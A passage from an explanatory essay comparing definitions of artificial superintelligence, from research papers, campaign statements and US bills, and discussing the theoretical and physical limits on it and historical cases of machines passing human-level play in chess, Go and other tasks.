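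The definition fixes the group's technology at 2010 levels because people become more capable as their tools improve. An engineer with a modern laptop can do calculations that would have taken a roomful of people in 1940, so without a fixed date, a standard of "better than human experts" would rise every year. If people could use any future technology, nothing could ever meet the standard, because they could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues consider ten years too short for the group to build an ASI from 2010 technology. History supports them, since the AI field has still not built one sixteen years after 2010.

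Because the date is fixed, the contest doesn't compare a system with people who have current tools. A system could beat the 2010 experts and still lose to a good team in 2026 that uses AI for most of its work. Genewein and colleagues considered a definition that deals with this, called "human obsolescence", which would count a system as an ASI once it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. Top chess programs have probably passed a test like this within chess, since a grandmaster's advice rarely improves their moves.

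They rejected it for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, because people working with AI might keep adding something long after the AI had surpassed unaided people. The name also wrongly suggests that people would have no role left. Even if they could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile, just as a client who can't improve an architect's drawings still decides what kind of house to build.

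If the group has 30,000 experts, it puts in 300,000 years of work over the decade. The million copies put in 50 million years of work in their one year, about 170 times as much. They would surely do better at translating every surviving court record from medieval Europe. They could also learn new skills. Many average people would make decent accountants after ten years of training, which would take the copies about ten weeks at 50 times human speed.

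But most people would not become leading mathematicians however long they studied, and the experts the copies are compared with include the best mathematicians alive. Some researchers expect groups of AI systems to become much more capable than their members. Unless that happens with the copies, they would outperform the experts on many tasks but do worse on many others, which is not enough for "virtually all".

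### Definitions in campaigns and in Congress

Outside research, the word appears in documents that call for bans or regulation. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (October 2025) reported that the signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

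The demand itself does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it mentions superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The company's copies do not meet this high standard. The standard is also ambiguous, because "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. A system that outperformed each person might still do worse than a research institute.

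Two proposals in the US Congress set much lower bars. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, and one of the program's jobs would be to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence. The bill counts an AI as a superintelligence if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

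- It can enable software or a device to "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can enable software or a device to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can enable software or a device to "potentially exhibit the capacity to independently modify or enhance its own functions", and this could plausibly let it get around human control.

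The second item is close to an ordinary definition of AGI. If "human" means a typical person, a single copy of the company's system running at normal speed satisfies it, so the other 999,999 copies make no difference. Whether the system is legally a superintelligence then depends on how well it works unsupervised and whether it could alter itself to escape control, neither of which is part of most researchers' definitions.

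Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that either "match or exceed" people's mental abilities across "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or are capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

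Other accounts of the bill use different words. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office three weeks earlier, mentions systems that "surpass human intelligence". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report (Cappelletti, 2026), says the bill defines a superintelligence as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could destroy or disempower humanity. The wording matters because "match or exceed" bans AGI, including a single copy of the company's system. "Exceed" alone does not ban a system that only equals people, though a prosecutor could argue that a million fast copies exceed them.

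Developers would need to know which wording applies, because the penalties go up to 20 years in prison. "A broad range" is also a weaker condition than "most". Claude Fable 5.2 does about two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects at least as well as the professionals did, so someone could argue that the summary's definition covers systems already on sale. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the abilities to deceive people and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a system could have these abilities without being good at much else.

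A legal bar this low can be defended, because a ban is useful only if it takes effect before anyone builds what it prohibits, and regulators could find it very hard to measure how far a system exceeds the best humans. But the resulting law against superintelligence mostly covers systems that researchers call something else. President Trump uses the word even more loosely. Roll Call reported that he told the UN General Assembly he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

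### An all-round expert and a brilliant mathematician

Two other imaginary systems help test the definitions. The first matches leading experts in every field, including law and oncology, but never surpasses them and works at ordinary human speed. The second is far better than any person at mathematics but no better than current chatbots at anything else.

| Definition | A million fast, average copies | The all-round expert | The mathematician |
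|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1990s wording | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 book | Yes, as a speed superintelligence | Only if "humans" means typical people | No |
| Morris and colleagues, top general level | No | No | No |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | No | No | No |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Probably not | A form between AGI and ASI | No |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | No |
| U.S. Senate bill of 2025 | Yes, if it is autonomous and could alter itself to escape control | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
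| Sanders and Casar, summary | Yes | Yes | No, unless it could plan humanity's disempowerment |

The all-round expert, a system with expert ability in every field, is the hardest to classify. It is better than any one person at almost everything, including the lawyer at oncology and the oncologist at law. But for any one task, there is someone who does it equally well. Most definitions of superintelligence require a system to be better than every person at every task, so this system does not meet them. Someone who compares it with one person at a time will still call it superintelligent, with some justification, since no human being has ever had that range.

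The system's breadth of expertise might also let it produce results that no specialist could. A doctor who also knew materials science might notice that an alloy from aircraft engines would suit a hip replacement. The system loses most of this advantage when compared with a well-coordinated team that includes both kinds of expert. Even so, Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system is arguably a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI as they define them.

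The mathematician is easier to classify. It doesn't meet Bostrom's general definition, which requires outperforming people in virtually all domains, though it might seem to fit his description of the quality form because it does intellectual work that people cannot. Morris and colleagues would put it beside AlphaFold, at the top level of the narrow column.

### How large a step each definition makes

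Under the two bills in Congress, superintelligence requires little or nothing beyond AGI. A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks counts as both in Sanders and Casar's summary, and the Senate bill adds only the requirements of autonomy and a capacity for self-modification. Bostrom's speed form of superintelligence also requires little beyond AGI for anyone with enough hardware. The company in the example reached it by running its existing system on faster chips, without discovering anything new.

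The top level of Morris and colleagues' grid is further away, since the system has to go from the median to better than everyone on most tasks. But a real AGI would be uneven, so it would already be better than everyone on some of those tasks and would need only a narrow lead on the rest. The step is largest under Bostrom's earlier definition and those of Kokotajlo and Lifland and of Genewein and colleagues. More copies of an average mind would not, or probably would not, meet these definitions, so someone has to find out how to make a much better mind. A forecast that superintelligence will follow AGI within months is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which definition it uses.

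The size of the step from AGI to superintelligence also depends on how AGI is defined. METR reserves the term "AGI" for AI that can do the great majority of non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that take months. By that standard, the all-round expert is only an AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter is stricter in one respect, because its AGI has to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A higher bar for AGI leaves less work to do between AGI and superintelligence, but it doesn't change the total difficulty of building superintelligence.

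Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula shows how much the definition of AGI can affect its distance from superintelligence. If the distance from the median professional to the best one is one unit on their logarithmic scale, the distance from the best professional to ASI is two. Superintelligence is therefore three units beyond an AGI that matches the median professional, and two units beyond one that matches the best professional in every field. Even that very strict definition leaves two-thirds of the distance from the median professional to ASI. The units measure skill, though, and the last two could take far more work than the first, or far less if AI does most of it.

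## What a superintelligence could do, and what would limit it

A million fast copies of an average mind could do things that no company can, because they run on computers. *From AGI to ASI* lists six advantages that digital systems have over brains, all of which grow with computing power. An AGI would also run on computers, so it would have these advantages to some degree. Each benefit is easiest to see by comparing a superintelligence with a single AGI that reads, thinks and remembers at one person's pace.

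### Six advantages of running on a computer

Input and output speed matters when there is a lot to read or control. Language models can already take in several books in seconds. Suppose a lawsuit depends on two million pages of company email. At two minutes a page, the human-speed AGI would need more than 30 working years to read them, while a superintelligence might finish in a morning. With the right sensors and controls, it could also watch every substation in a national power grid at once and adjust each one as conditions changed.

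This speed may have a drawback. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people form compact models of the world and of each other because they take in and pass on so little information at a time. A machine without that limit might never learn to form such models. Genewein and colleagues answer that models trained on human writing seem to pick up at least some human abstractions, though it is unclear whether that is enough.

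Faster processing shortens the thinking itself. At 100 times human speed, a week of continuous thought takes less than two hours. A superintelligence could work out how an unfamiliar cyberattack operates, then write and test a defense while the attack was still going on, whereas the human-speed AGI would finish days too late.

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, but a superintelligence with a large working memory could hold all 500,000 lines of a program. It might notice that a change to line 40,000 breaks an assumption on line 410,000. The human-speed AGI would have to rely on notes, as programmers do, and might never look at those two lines together. A large working memory would not by itself let a superintelligence learn from experience, which takes long-term memory.

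Because a program does not depend on particular hardware, it can move to another computer, perhaps even while it is running. If chips ten times faster came out, a superintelligence could start using them the same day without losing what it knew. It could also spread its parts over several data centers, or shut down for a decades-long space flight and resume on arrival. For a system fixed at human speed, a spare computer would reduce the risk of being lost but wouldn't speed up its thinking.

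An exact copy of an AI includes its memories as well as its code. Suppose one instance has spent months studying a river and its dams. When the river floods, its operators could turn it into 5,000 instances in the time it takes to copy the files, send one to each threatened town, and stop them when the water falls. A single AGI would have to help the towns one after another. But as copies of one instance, the 5,000 would have the same blind spots.

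People share what they have learned through speech and writing, which is slow and loses a lot of information. Identical copies of a neural network can share the adjustments that training makes to their parameters. If 1,000 copies each spend a day studying different medical scans, each could finish with about 1,000 days of experience, which would take the human-speed AGI almost three years. Records of decisions made by others are less useful. If a doctor gives the strongest drug to the sickest patients, the records may make the drug look deadly, and a system that only reads the records cannot test this by giving the drug to other patients.

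### A score for intelligence in general

To ask how far intelligence could go in principle, researchers need a scale that doesn't stop at the best human. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent in an environment, where it takes actions and receives observations and rewards. The environment might be a maze, or a game of chess against a particular opponent. The Legg-Hutter score covers every environment that a computer program could produce:

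score = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist is perfect in the simplest one and useless in the other two, while a generalist is fairly good in all three.

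| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | **0.5** | **0.525** |

The generalist wins, but only just. If it earned 0.57 in each environment instead of 0.6, it would lose.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It treats every program that could be producing what it observes as a hypothesis about the world, and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose AIXI presses a lever four times and gets a reward on the second and fourth presses. It could be that every second press gives a reward, or that only the second and fourth ever do. Both hypotheses fit, but the first takes a shorter program, so AIXI considers it more likely.

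AIXI then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, averaged over all the hypotheses that still fit its observations, and takes the first step of the best one. It repeats the calculation after each new observation. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because trying a second lever has a high expected reward whenever the result is likely to be useful later.

No agent has a higher weighted average reward than AIXI over all computable environments, but some agents do better in particular environments. For example, if there are two unmarked doors and the prize is behind the left one, an agent that always goes left will beat AIXI.

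No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation involves every possible program, including those that run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved that there is no general method for telling whether a program that has produced no output after a billion steps will ever produce any. A computer can get closer to AIXI by running more programs for longer, but doing this by brute force takes an enormous amount of computation. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible programs just 300 bits long, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The score can also only be approximated, so Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical test based on it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

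None of this makes ASI impossible, because an ASI only has to outperform large groups of human experts, who fall far short of AIXI. AIXI shows that the scale continues well past human level, with no special barrier at that level. It doesn't show how to build anything that scores higher, or what resources that would take. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build one.

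Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical support for current methods, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. A language model learns to predict text, and a large enough network trained on varied enough data could, in principle, approach the ideal predictor inside AIXI. Developers would then add planning to turn the predictor into an agent. But today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

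In the original theory, AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of its world, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable. A real system runs on a machine that it could damage or that someone could switch off. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this limitation with agents that can reason about worlds containing themselves and others like them.

### Whether all computable worlds are the right test

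People live in one world, and they may reasonably care little about an agent's average performance across all the others. If the shortest program that simulates a realistic hospital were a million bits long, the hospital's weight in the Legg-Hutter score would be 2^(−1,000,000), so an agent would gain almost nothing by running it very well. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this objection. Researchers could count only tasks of human interest, but they would have to make strong assumptions about which tasks those are, and AIXI would lose many of its guarantees.

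The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language that reversed the order of the three environments above, the weights would be 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The specialist's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, and the generalist's would stay at 0.525. Changing the language can change a weight only by a limited factor, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. This is the usual defense of the measure, but a translator of just 100 bits still allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A change that large matters a great deal when ranking two real systems, though it hardly matters in a proof about the long run.

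*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of a preference for simple hypotheses to justify their score. The paper is about decisions with missing data, where this preference is hardest to defend. If half the patients leave a drug trial, the simplest guess is that they did as well as those who stayed. Nothing in the data supports this, and they may have left because the drug made them ill. A bad guess gets corrected when more observations keep coming in, but the patients who left provide none, so a more intelligent analyst would know no more about what happened to them.

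### Physical limits and missing information

Missing data is one of several limits that Genewein and colleagues think would apply to any ASI. Some come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, so a message from London to Sydney takes at least 57 milliseconds, and a reply takes just as long. To a mind thinking 1,000 times faster than a person, each exchange would be like a wait of almost two minutes, so a system spread over the planet could not think quickly as a single unit. Other physical laws limit how much information a region of space can hold and how fast a given mass can compute.

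Landauer's principle also sets a minimum energy for computing. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts and, by Bostrom's estimate, performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, which works out to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would be using nearly 70,000 times the minimum. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that physics leaves a lot of room above human level.

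Other limits would affect an ASI much sooner. To find out whether a cancer drug improves five-year survival, doctors have to wait five years, unless someone can simulate the human body precisely enough to replace the trial. Factories and bridges also take time to build, however quickly someone designs them. And small measurement errors can ruin a forecast. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments 1,000 times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

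On some tasks, people already perform as well as possible. The best forecast for a fair coin is a 50% chance of heads, and a superintelligence couldn't improve on it. Elections leave more room for improvement than coin flips and less than chess, but nobody knows how much better than the best human forecasters a machine could do. ASI has to be superhuman only at *virtually* all tasks, so a few tasks with no room for improvement don't rule it out. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. But they say the known limits don't show whether an ASI could cure aging or simulate a whole brain.

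### Problems that are hard for any computer

Logic would also limit a superintelligence. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, and Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. People face both limits too. Engineers get around Turing's limit by writing programs simple enough to check.

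Complexity theory deals with problems that a computer could solve in principle but that might take far too long. One example, from Lance Fortnow, is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly, since it has only 44,850 pairs. But no one knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think not, and if they are right, no superintelligence could solve all such problems efficiently.

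That limit would restrict an ASI less than it seems to, because it concerns exact answers and the hardest cases. A delivery company, for example, loses little by using a route 1% longer than the shortest possible one. Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical cases of problems that textbooks once presented as hard enough to give up on. Chess programs likewise beat every human, although chess has not been solved.

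A few limits do apply to approximate answers. Suppose a museum wants guards at one or both ends of every corridor, with as few guards as possible. A simple method is to find an unguarded corridor, put guards at both ends, and repeat, which never uses more than twice the minimum number. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee a noticeably better result for every museum, though the minimum may be easy to find for a particular one.

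### A presumed limit that turned out to be false

Later that month, AI disproved another conjecture about what computers cannot do. The conjecture concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any set of *n* yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. Each condition can be met in any of three ways, as in "Ana speaks, or Ben speaks, or Chen stays home". Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 choices.

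In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero. Roughly, each extra choice would multiply the work by at least some fixed factor. Researchers have used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove either a stronger version of the hypothesis or the unique games conjecture in the near future.

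OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which also refutes the stronger version of the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had independently found the core of a similar algorithm ten days earlier, with no human input. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

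Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's result grows in proportion to *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). This is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, but for small fractions *n* must be extremely large. Ignoring constant factors and using logarithms to base 2, the factor multiplying *n* is 1 when *n* is 65,536 and falls to a half only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

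The algorithm's large constant factors limit it further. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the faster version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ choices and conditions. No computer could store a problem of that size. The algorithm also gives no new results for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods already used for practical 3-SAT problems.

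The refutation of ETH is a good reason to distrust claims that an ASI could never do something when they rest on an unproved conjecture. Turing's theorem can't be refuted this way, because it has a proof. However, the refutation of ETH didn't give anyone a faster way to solve a real problem. Results about how the work grows for enormous inputs can be misleading in practice, since a problem that is hard in theory may still be manageable, and finding that a problem is easier in theory may not make it any easier to solve.

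P versus NP remains open. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's large October release of mathematics brought an answer no closer, and that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he says he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader called this a bold prediction because AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. Fortnow has admitted that in 2022 he had not imagined that AI would find proofs by itself within five years.

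A proof that P equals NP might change little outside cryptography. Fortnow says people are running out of other practical problems that would need P to equal NP. But if the two differ, and well-designed codes are as hard to break as cryptographers believe, a superintelligence might still have to steal the key to read an encrypted message.

### Intelligence and power

Stealing a key takes access as well as intelligence. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and argue that the word "intelligence" obscures the difference between capability and power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They say this distinction rebuts the idea that superintelligent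 AI would make human labor unnecessary (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

Human history is their best evidence. People's brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, but tools and accumulated knowledge now let people cross oceans in hours and cure infections that used to kill them. Barack and Jaegle (2022) make a related philosophical argument in *Extended Intelligence*, that the ability to perform tasks belongs to an agent together with its context, including its language, technology and other agents. For example, a heart surgeon alone on an island cannot do heart surgery because she has no equipment or staff.

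An ASI's power would also depend partly on people's trust. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* points out that President Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, not from being the world's best strategist. An ASI might design an excellent drug, but it would still need a laboratory to make it, volunteers to take it, and a regulator to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep control of steps like these, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

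The argument is strong against the idea that a brilliant machine could do anything as soon as someone switched it on, but weaker against the concept of superintelligence. DeepMind's definition, for example, compares an ASI with experts who have a fixed set of tools, so the definition can be coherent even if intelligence alone brings little power.

The history of technology also supports the other side. People built up tools and knowledge by thinking, talking and teaching, while chimpanzees did not, though they had the same forests and stones. A superintelligence made of many copies could share what it learned far faster than people can, so it might also build up knowledge and tools faster. People might also give it power willingly, without being tricked. Companies already let AI agents browse the web and change customer records because it saves them work, and they would have more reason to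 do so if the agents were better than their staff.

A superintelligence would need a lot of knowledge that isn't in any library, such as how a new alloy behaves after ten years in seawater. It could choose better experiments than people would and learn more from each result, but a person or machine would still have to put the alloy in the sea.

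## What "hardest to build" means, and how machines passed human level before

People who call superintelligence the hardest type of AI to build may mean that it will be the last to arrive, that it needs the most work in total, that it takes the largest step beyond the type before it, that it is the least certain to be possible, or that it is the hardest to make safe.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as with the top floor of a ten-story building. Builders finish that floor last, and ten floors take more work than nine. But once the ninth floor is standing and the crane is in place, adding a tenth may be much easier than digging the foundations was. Whether the ground can bear the extra weight and how people on the top floor would escape a fire are separate questions.

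The claim that ASI will arrive last is very common. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, find it in both Kurzweil and Bostrom. In 2005 Kurzweil expected narrow AI to become steadily broader until it was as flexible as people. Bostrom's 2014 book describes a machine that first matches an ordinary human, then all of humanity combined, and finally goes far beyond that. Such a sequence also implies that ASI needs the most total work, since each stage adds to the work already done.

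The size of the last step is more disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks it is small. Grace (2015) argues in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that general AI would probably need some time to get from minimum-wage competence to the level of an AI researcher.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the usual concept of ASI makes sense. *From AGI to ASI* is more optimistic that ASI is possible, but accepts that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. The claim about safety comes up mostly in campaigns. PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* warns of a risk of extinction if ASI arrives before anyone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals people intend.

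Popular explainers often assert that ASI is the hardest type without saying which of these they mean or giving an argument. Some, such as UBS's, present the three types as stages. Listing them in order of ability makes the last stage look the hardest, but it doesn't show how much work separates one stage from the next.

### What follows from the definitions

Two of the five claims can be shown without evidence about technology. An ASI is far more capable than people at virtually all mental tasks, so it is also at least as capable as a person at most of them, which makes it an AGI. ASI therefore cannot arrive before AGI, though the first ASI could also be the first AGI.

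The same argument from inclusion applies to total difficulty. Let W(AGI) be the least work that would produce any AGI, and W(ASI) the least work that would produce any ASI. The cheapest ASI is also an AGI, and there may be cheaper AGIs, so:

W(AGI) ≤ W(ASI)

This leaves open how much harder ASI is to build than AGI. If the easiest AGI to build takes 100 units of work, the easiest ASI could take 101 or 10,000. It could even take the same 100, if the first system good enough to be an AGI turned out to be an ASI as well. Because ASI includes AGI, it takes at least as much work in total, but that is no reason to think that the step from AGI to ASI is large.

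The argument doesn't cover narrow AI, because an AGI is not a narrow system. Narrow AI counts as the easiest type because its simplest examples are very easy to build, but narrow systems vary widely in difficulty. A student can write a tic-tac-toe program in an afternoon, whereas a program that predicted earthquakes to the day might be harder to build than an AGI, if anyone could build it at all.

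The argument fails under some definitions of AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that the philosopher Susan Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behavior on ordinary mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. An ASI might be immediately distinguishable because it answers too well or makes an odd mistake that no person would make. Strict AGI could then come after ASI, or never. The test for AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues raises a similar problem because it requires full marks in all ten abilities. An ASI may have a few gaps, and even one could make it fail the test.

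Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect gaps like this even in the most capable systems. They also argue that any way of combining many abilities into a single amount of intelligence is arbitrary. This objection doesn't affect the argument from inclusion, which compares a system with people one task at a time and never adds up the results. But claiming that the step to ASI is the *largest* requires a common unit for measuring steps. Years of work is a reasonable choice, though the number of years depends on how many people are working and what tools they have.

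### Whether AGI and ASI could arrive together

The order of arrival matters little in practice if ASI follows AGI within months. Because capabilities are uneven, the first AGI is likely to be superhuman in many fields already, but superhuman ability in the remaining fields may not follow quickly.

Unevenness alone doesn't shorten the wait between AGI and ASI, however. Suppose a system reaches human level in mathematics in year 1, in law in year 4 and in management in year 9, and needs three more years in each field to far surpass people. It becomes an AGI in year 9 and an ASI in year 12. If it had reached human level in all three fields in year 9, the wait would also have been three years. The early lead in mathematics makes the new AGI more impressive, but it brings ASI closer only if the system can use its mathematics to improve at management.

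The wait depends on how fast the slowest fields go from human level to far beyond it. It could be very short if a single missing ability were holding back many fields. A system might have more legal knowledge than any lawyer but be unable to retain what a client told it last week. A single upgrade that gave it a working long-term memory might then take it from worse than a competent lawyer to better than the best one. The wait would be long if the last fields to reach human level were also slow to improve beyond it.

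### How long machines took to cross the human range

Machines have already passed the best people at a number of tasks. For several of these tasks, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, chose a beginner's standard and a top human standard, then looked for the year a machine first met each one.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
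| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Checkers | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | About 20 years |
| Labeling images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Chess has the most useful record because players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, roughly the rating of a program from 1957. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but a single match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006 as the date when machines passed the best humans, because a program called Rybka was then rated 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851.

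Programs gained about 2,100 points over those 49 years, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, up another 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. Programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed human level, which suggests that it was not a hard point to pass. If the ratings are comparable with human ones, the 2020 program would take about 98% of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The comparison of rates is rough, though, because the 1957 rating comes from a graph with no stated source, and a point gained at 3000 may take more work than one gained at 1000.

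Records for Go are worse, since early programs didn't enter rated tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs were beating beginners by 1987. Programs reached the top human level in May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the highest-ranked player. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion in about six months. That rapid progress came after decades of slower improvement.

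Two of the end dates rest on matches that don't show the machine could beat the best human player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses a 1994 match between the checkers program Chinook and the champion Marion Tinsley, who withdrew with cancer after six draws. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's world circuit. The win puts AlphaStar at a high professional level, but not above every human.

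Machines went from beginner to expert level much faster in image labeling. The task was to name what a picture contained, with five guesses allowed. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) based its beginner's standard on five people, the researchers and a few friends, who scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. A neural network passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%, and by 2015 another had reached 95.5%, slightly ahead of a trained human's 94.9%. That human was the better of only two expert annotators, and someone who practiced image labeling as seriously as people practice chess might have stayed ahead of the machines for longer. Researchers had also worked on image recognition for more than 14 years before machines caught up with beginners.

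Programs that diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors identify from photographs of the back of the eye, started much closer to expert level. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares them with 14 ophthalmologists, who on average caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. A program from 1996 caught 88.4% but cleared only 83.5%. In late 2016 a Google system caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, which put it level with a group of eight specialists. Johnson describes this as about ten years of progress, but going from nearly expert to expert took 20 years, from 1996 to 2016.

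None of these cases suggests a barrier at human level. According to Freedom to Tinker (2018), a blog on technology policy, a machine's error rate on tasks that have one typically falls exponentially, passes the human rate and keeps falling. For example, if a program's error rate starts at 20% and halves every year, it will be 10%, 5% and then 2.5%. If the human rate is 5%, the program matches it in the second year. That matters to the people whose work it affects, but nothing in the program's development has to change at that point.

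### Whether general AI would cross as slowly

The histories suggest that the human range is wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes Yudkowsky's argument that it is narrow. He reasons that people's brains are almost identical compared with other animals' brains, so the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein should be tiny on a scale of all possible minds. People notice the differences among themselves because they care about them. On his view, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range should quickly pass the top.

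In board games, machines took decades to cross the supposedly tiny range of human ability. Grace sees no reason why general AI should be faster by default. If general AI combines many skills, and each one moves through the human range gradually and at a different time, its overall level should also rise gradually.

But chess may be a poor guide to intelligence in general. A reader of Grace's essay pointed out that grandmasters are both clever and highly trained, so the gap between them and beginners partly reflects thousands of hours of practice. The gap in general intelligence alone could be much smaller. If so, developers would cross it quickly by improving a model's broad training, without training it separately for each job.

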